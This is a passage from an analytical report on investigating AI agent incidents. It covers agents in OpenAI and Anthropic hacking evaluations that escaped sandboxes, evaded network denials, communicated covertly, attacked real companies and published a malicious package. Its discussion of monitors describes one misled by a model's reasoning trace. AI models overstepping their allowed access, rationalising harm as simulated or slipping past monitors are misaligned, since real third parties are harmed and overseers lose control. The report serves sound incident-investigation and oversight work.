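GPT-5.6 Sol also had something of a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack. The team didn't catch it lying but wasn't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer might have been a better check. For the most important claims, investigators should save the passages that an AI analyst relied on and have a person read them in context.

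Guardrails can also obstruct an investigation. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its analysts first sent their logs to leading commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and The Stack reports that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

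The outside team had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking classifiers. Investigators who expect to analyse attack logs should arrange access to a suitable model before they need it.

### A denial and an early alert

OpenAI's report describes a denial that did not stop an agent. On 9 July an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls denied the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

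The later connection might be hard to find in a network log, which would probably list Artifactory as the source instead of the agent. Artifactory's own request log would be a better place to look. A similar sequence had occurred days earlier. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through a rebuilt Artifactory failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded shortly after midnight on 8 July.

The records also show what OpenAI had reason to know before the attack. In late May an internal team observed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

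Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed. OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the main message board appeared on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

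Those positions are compatible. The alert and the responders' findings show that some staff knew agents were communicating and moving through the network. They don't show that senior staff knew, or that anybody foresaw an attack on another company. OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. To judge the decision of 27 June, an investigator would need the on-call notes, the escalation rules and a list of other alerts from that period. If similar alerts were usually harmless, the decision would look more reasonable.

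On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in the company's monitoring tool. Depending on what those credentials permitted, an agent might have been able to interfere with monitoring, so investigators should check the tool's later records, including its alerts, against another source.

### OpenAI's control over the outside inquiry

OpenAI set the period that the outside inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

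But the dates of the outside team's review excluded the first message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and the company's own investigation. The team also didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which left that question to OpenAI's later log review. The review period included the alert of 27 June, but the questions didn't cover OpenAI's response to it, so the team could not check the company's account of that response.

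OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The team's private version contained more than 100 quotations from reasoning traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the container resets, the agents' budgets and the internal model's training, citing intellectual property. Readers therefore can't fully check the team's estimate of how much activity the resets erased.

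The team states at the start of its report that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions. OpenAI attested that the transcripts themselves were unredacted, and the team noticed no evidence to the contrary. The team also disclosed that it changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts, and that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some decisions about wording and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

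The arrangement was still much better than having no outside access. OpenAI invited the team back twice, supplied the larger dataset after the coverage test exposed the gap, and raised the limits on how quickly the team could use its models. The team called this an excellent precedent. An investigator negotiating similar access could ask at the outset for transcripts chosen by a simple, documented search rule instead of a selection of relevant ones, and for an independent record to test the result against.

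Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt the agents had received, their actual messages, and any code. Hugging Face's technical account, published a month earlier, included code and evidence from its systems.

State authorities may obtain more records. In August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can cover records outside the scope of the voluntary inquiry, such as the on-call notes from 27 June.

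## Inferring cause and motive from agent records

The refund agent's logs are strong evidence that a refusal was followed by 31 smaller lookups. They don't establish that the refusal caused the lookups, because the agent might have fetched the records in small batches anyway. They also don't establish the agent's motive for collecting the data.

A claim about cause is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and a log only records what did happen. With a language model, unlike a human employee, an investigator can test such a claim by resampling, which means restoring the transcript to the point just before an action, changing one detail, and running the model again. Suppose a guardrail refused an agent's export, and the agent then retrieved the records through small lookups. If the model makes small lookups in 70 of 100 re-runs with the original refusal, and in 5 of 100 when the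 guardrail allows the export, then the refusal caused the agent to split up the request. It probably didn't cause the agent to collect the data, since an agent whose export succeeds gets all the records at once.

Investigators can similarly test for motive by checking which information changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent treated the cap as a technical limit on file size, a refusal stating that support staff may not collect customer data in bulk should stop it. If it was following an instruction planted in the ticket, removing the instruction should stop it. These tests don't require deciding whether a model wants anything, and they don't establish intent in the legal sense.

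In 2026 Anthropic explained a set of incidents from what its models had written, then tested the explanation and withdrew it.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and had found the incidents by the next day. In each case, the prompt told a model that it had no internet access and asked it to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

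This review relied on AI agents to search the material, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports that staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, with signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

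The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that detected only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The first stage would also miss any harm that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

### The four incidents

Claude Mythos 5 found a document stating that the fictional company's staff regularly installed a software package. The package didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. To register an account, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

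Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then discovered a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for a replacement, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

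In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It then entered a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others.

### From the July explanation to the September one

In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly called the environment a simulation in their reasoning traces, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it was one. It also cautiously noted that its most recent model had stopped on its own, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

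By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing two failures in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September report confirmed both, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic wrote that its July report had been too confident about the models' beliefs because it relied only on what the models had written. Some coverage still repeated the old explanation. The Next Web's article on the September assessment said that the environment had accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it."

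Anthropic used four methods to reach its new conclusion.

### Reading the reasoning trace

At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It never systematically tested whether it was in one.

Anthropic found only three places in the trace, about 1% of actions, where the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. In the trace, the model described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in 27%. Researchers then showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, and something in its context during the incident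 led it to interpret it differently.

Anthropic attributes this to bias. But the fresh copies also lacked the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the model's reasonable reliance on that statement, and the comparison doesn't separate this from bias.

This method is limited because models don't write down everything that affects their actions. If an agent writes out a harmful plan and then carries it out, the trace is strong evidence that the harm was not an accident. An innocent explanation in the trace is much weaker evidence of an accident, because a model that is mistaken and a model that is rationalising could both write it.

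### Asking the model afterwards

Researchers can cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and sample the answer many times. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime.

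Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to "1 to 2% or less" without any new evidence.

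Questions can also lead the model. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system. When then asked who had granted the authority, and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none. The internal research model admitted at least some bias in all its answers, but the question had already described the bias. Such answers show what a model will accept when it is suggested, which may differ from what influenced the original action.

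### Resampling with edited evidence

Anthropic edited the transcripts at key moments, re-ran the models and used another AI model to classify the results. This method, called resampling, doesn't depend on the models' own accounts of their behavior.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs that the internet was real | 88% noted that the target might be real, up from about 11%; about 45% acted outside the sandbox either way |
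| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | None continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal research model, same point | Company made to look fictitious | None stopped |
| Internal research model, same point | Reasoning made to begin with a statement that the company was real | All stopped |
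| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% accessed the company's site |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record of a long-established business | 67% accessed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% accessed it, nearly all only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | None accessed it |

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. That evidence changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. It did have some effect on the model's actions, since a single unambiguous line stopped the original plan, but the model mostly carried on when the evidence left room for doubt.

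Opus 4.7 apparently acted for a different reason, treating anything it could reach from the exercise as a permitted target. More proof that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour because it already described the company as real, but a notice about permission made a large difference. In the re-runs, its reasoning included questions about who owned the site or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

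In its July report, Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that the internal research model had stopped once in the original run. Replays of that moment undermine this reading, because the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later. If each group of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance over 100 actions would be about 43%. If the model's decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

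Another edit gave this model a way to abandon the task without penalty. Each time, it took that option within four turns of finding its target gone. Having no such option was therefore probably one cause of the attack, which is consistent with the January model's eight attempts to give up.

Researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. An investigator who finds a clear instruction in a transcript should therefore check how much activity came between that instruction and the harmful action.

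In resampling, edited evidence may look artificial, and an AI model has to invent the tool results once a re-run departs from the original. The re-run also starts from everything the agent did before the chosen point, so it can't show whether a fresh run would have reached that point.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic used one tool that describes this activity in words and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning included the claim that the environment was simulated, the first tool described the internal activity as a sign of something real.

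The first tool can produce made-up descriptions, and even an accurate one may be ambiguous. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing" while it was answering a question about possible harm. That phrase could refer to a hidden motive or just to the answer, which was an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak support.

Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For questions of cause, resampling seems to deserve more trust than that ranking gives it, because it compares original runs with edited ones. A badly calibrated AI grader can distort a single rate, but it will often distort both sets of runs in similar ways, so the difference between them is more reliable. Anthropic makes this point about its own graders, whose judgements it could not all check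 by hand. The AI analysts in the OpenAI inquiry also made errors.

### Causes outside the transcript

These methods explain how a model behaved in a particular situation, but not how it acquired the tendency to behave that way. To investigate that, Anthropic examined its training records. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't proceed and one without them. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

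A later experiment supports that view. Researchers started from the same partly trained model and added a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This applies the same kind of comparison as resampling to training. Anthropic still found no single root cause.

An incident can have several causes at once. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the evaluation partner's environment had been sealed off as intended. Its prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and some tasks became impossible partway through. A report should include the misconfiguration because it is the easiest cause to fix, but the misconfiguration alone does not explain the model's conduct.

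Outsiders can check some of this work because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. As written, this access is broader than what OpenAI gave its outside team.

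### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

The evaluations ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic later ran several of them over the three main incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | 7% | 55% |
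| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Would have flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

New monitors that block sandbox escapes in real time also caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic built them after the incidents.

The hacking classifiers' success is less impressive than it looks because they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise, and so would have stopped the legitimate test too. When researchers scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many before any model had reached the internet. Auto mode is a fairer test of whether a check could distinguish the attacks from the exercise, and it largely failed on the internal research model, possibly because that run looked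 so much like an ordinary exercise. Auto mode's percentages describe actions in a fixed transcript, as do those from OpenAI's later test of its own reviewer. In a few re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks and was blocked again.

The transcript monitor missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning trace described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. When researchers removed the trace and kept the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

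Removing the trace doesn't work in every case. In the internal research model's case, the monitor raised an alert only because the model had described the harm in its trace. Investigators who use AI to search transcripts should therefore search both with and without the reasoning traces, and read the cases where the results differ.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay study

In the AISI incident, the agent had less reason to treat the internet as simulated, because AISI had deliberately given it access. One reasoning trace, quoted by iTnews, included the conclusion that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

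*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. AISI researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some re-runs the model continued its task with simulated tool results, and in others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

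After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 facts. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had a much larger effect than the facts did.

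Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic, when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model's answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence of what it considered while acting. "It knew this was harmful" may be too strong a conclusion even if the model answers correctly whenever it is asked.

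The errors in the models' answers are better evidence of motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, though human programmers also use such tools. All the invalid arguments pointed towards a simulation. Ordinary carelessness would probably have also produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

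The study and Anthropic's replays share a problem, because a model that calls either one simulated is correct. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain the result. A replay without harmful behaviour can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it noticed the test. AISI recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the model described real people as simulated.

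### Why keep reasoning traces

Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning because the model might learn to hide its actual reasoning, but it disclosed in August that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. Investigators should ask the provider whether this happened to the model in question. If it did, a trace with no suspicious passages is weaker evidence of innocence.

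Traces are still worth keeping. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an agent considers deceiving an evaluator and then answers honestly, its output is the same as if it had never considered it. Only the trace can show the difference. Traces also help investigators decide where to look. Anthropic got a specific claim to test from actions 81 and 82, that the model was confident it was in a simulation. The claim was useful even though it didn't explain the behaviour. Without the trace, researchers would have had to guess which of nearly 1,900 actions mattered.

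The sensible policy is to store traces, avoid training on them, and confirm anything important by another method. Investigators should request the full text of the traces, which AISI had for every model it analysed, because a summary might omit the hesitation at action 81.

### What to store for a replay

Investigators need to replay an incident on the exact model version involved, because another model may behave differently on the same transcript. In re-runs of the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back at the key moment about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always did. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. A product name may not be enough to identify the version. The January incident, for example, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that differed from the released one.

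Investigators also need every prompt, word for word. Kirgis and colleagues list three sources of instructions: the task, the scaffolding and the model provider. Small differences in wording may matter. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model may discover that it does have access. The stored input should include guardrail refusals and the summaries that compaction produces. After one such summary, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40%.

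Tool results must be complete, in the form the model received them. Investigators can't collect them again because websites and databases change. PyPI, for example, removed the malicious package within an hour. If the log cuts long results short, the replayed model will have less information than the original had. To continue the replay past the recorded events, investigators also need descriptions of the tools and the state of the systems behind them, so that a simulator can give plausible replies.

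Sampling settings control how a model chooses its next word. One of them, temperature, sets how varied those choices are. If investigators replay a transcript at the wrong temperature, a rare action could look common or never appear. Even with the right settings, they may need to replay each version of the transcript dozens of times to test a model, while a fixed rule needs only one replay.

The retailer could save its prompts, tool results and settings itself, but not the model, which runs on the provider's computers and which the provider may withdraw. When the retailer asks for deletion to stop, it should also ask the provider to keep that version of the model available and to say for how long.

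## What laws and standards require to be recorded

A replay needs far more records than the main laws on AI require companies to keep. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general logging law, but its logging rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and only to systems it classes as high-risk. Older laws on health data, trading and vehicles already cover some of what agents do, because they apply to an activity whether a person or a program carries it out.

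### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

Article 12 concerns how a system is built. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
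2. the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
3. the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The article names specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because input data is required only for matches, a log can meet the minimum without holding any image from a search that found nobody, a gap also seen in guardrail logs.

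Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs (activemind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

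Six months is short for some incidents. Anthropic did not find its January case until August, and a company that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted the relevant ones in July. A regulator could argue that six months was too short for a particular system, but only after the logs had been deleted.

Both duties also apply only to logs under the company's control. If a guardrail vendor holds the only copy of the decision records and neither the provider nor the deployer controls it, neither article clearly requires anyone to keep it. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement doesn't cover most free and open-source tools, or a guardrail that the deployer bought separately.

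An investigator should also check who the law treats as the provider. The Act's definition, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, includes a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that built an agent from a bought model could therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer, while the model's supplier would be the provider of the model only. If the agent were high-risk, the retailer would have both the provider's and the deployer's retention duties.

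### From when the rules apply

The logging rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I. As of December 2026, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) therefore do not yet bind any company. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

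Some systems may remain exempt even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The test applies to the type and model, not to each copy, so a provider that first sold a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without adding a log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

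AI agents rarely keep the same design for years, so the definition of a significant change matters. The Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A system sold before the deadline never needed such an assessment, so it is unclear how the test applies to a routine model update.

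Product law may also replace parts of the logging rules. The amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to machinery law by August 2028, including requirements for log retention. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where product law gives equal protection. This power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26(6).

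The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can now order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess its compliance with the Act, and can fine a company that disobeys. This new power could matter more to an investigation than the retention periods. It mainly covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It would probably not cover a retailer that runs its own agent on another company's model, because national authorities supervise such companies. An order also cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted or never wrote.

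### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

The logging rules probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Handling refunds isn't one of the listed uses. If the retailer also used the agent to screen job applicants or to assess whether customers could afford to buy on credit, it would normally be high-risk.

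An agent sold for general office work is harder to classify, because a customer could use it for hiring, lending or neither. The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as intended if the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

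On this reading, many general-purpose agents would be high-risk unless their providers clearly restricted them. That is hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the draft that Annex III covers only a limited set of uses. Providers can reasonably object that a tool isn't intended for hiring just because someone could use it that way. The Commission answers that the provider controls how it describes the product. An investigator would therefore need the sales pages and usage policy as they were when the provider supplied the agent.

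The draft also closes some loopholes. According to the European Commission, putting a person in the loop does not change a system's class, because its purpose stays the same. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change the class either, if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider can still claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

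Under Article 25, a deployer that changes an agent's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not convert the system to high-risk use. A retailer that used its refund agent to screen job applications could become responsible for a logging system it did not design, with no right to the original provider's help.

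The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and even a final version would not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Denied actions, reasoning traces and tamper-evidence

Article 12 does not mention denied actions, but there is a good argument that it covers many of them. An attempt to export every customer's data, for example, helps to identify a risk even if a guardrail stops it. A provider could justify leaving out some denials, but hardly all, by arguing that the level of detail need only suit the system's purpose and that many denials are timeouts or false alarms.

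Who supplied the guardrail may matter more, because Articles 19 and 26(6) cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates. Those logs probably include the guardrail's decision records if the provider built the guardrail into the agent. But a deployer that bought a guardrail from another company and placed it at the network boundary could argue that the guardrail's records belong to a different product.

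The articles do not mention reasoning traces either. A provider could discard the traces and still serve all three of Article 12's purposes reasonably well by logging every input, output and tool call. The investigations by Anthropic and AISI give good practical reasons to keep the traces, but it is hard to read the present wording as requiring it.

Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so a log that its operator could freely edit might satisfy it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That may give a log some protection from intruders, but not from the operator, who is authorised. The AI Office can fine a company that sends it incorrect or misleading information, which discourages falsification but does not make it easier to detect.

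People disagree about how much Article 12 requires on human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which system events don't show.

This fits the evidence on approval prompts as a description of how incidents happen, but it is less certain as a reading of the law. Article 12 requires biometric systems to record who verified a result, which suggests that the legislators deliberately left this requirement out for other systems. However, the list of records for biometric systems is only a minimum for that kind of system and doesn't narrow the general duty.

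Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight, which gives them a separate reason to keep evidence of it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that teams often rely on an organisation chart. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

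The Commission may settle some of these points in guidelines that the 2026 amendment requires it to issue on applying Articles 25 and 26 and the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models inside most agents. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate and secure them, and track and document serious incidents.

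These duties produce records about the model, such as its test results and known limits. They don't require the provider to log each action a customer's agent takes. Under them, a provider of a leading model should have evaluations and incident files that an authority can request, even when the agent built on that model isn't high-risk.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to show compliance with these rules. Its safety chapter commits signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, ten times the minimum for high-risk systems' logs. This commitment covers only the information the provider gathered about the incident, not records of all the activity in which an investigator might later find another incident.

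Commitment 8 of the Code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for the part of the commitment it identifies as most in need of clarification.

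Such a document could help investigators with questions they cannot answer from any activity log. For OpenAI's alert of 27 June, a clear allocation of responsibility would show who should have learned of the alert and who had the authority to stop the run, but not whether those people heard of it.

### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards should eventually supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a system following a harmonised European standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity begins only when the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Harmonised standards are voluntary, because companies may comply in other ways.

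Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, provides terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

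In spring 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 became a final draft and prEN 18229-1 went out for formal comment, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Smith explains that the European programme builds on technical foundations from the international one. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave providers less than six months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the European programme already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

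An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reported that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared. The rest were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It presents the Code of Practice as a comparable tool, but the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

Investigators can't yet use a finished European standard to determine which fields an operator's log should have contained. A company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 24970 should be able to state which draft it used and which events it chose to log. If the final standard leaves the choice of events to the operator's risk assessment, as its link to risk management suggests, investigators should request that assessment along with the log.

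### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. In the paper, the centre asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way, and how to link an action to the person who authorised it. Both problems are among the main weaknesses of current guardrail logs. NIST does not regulate private companies, and the paper only invites responses, so operators breach no requirement by ignoring it.

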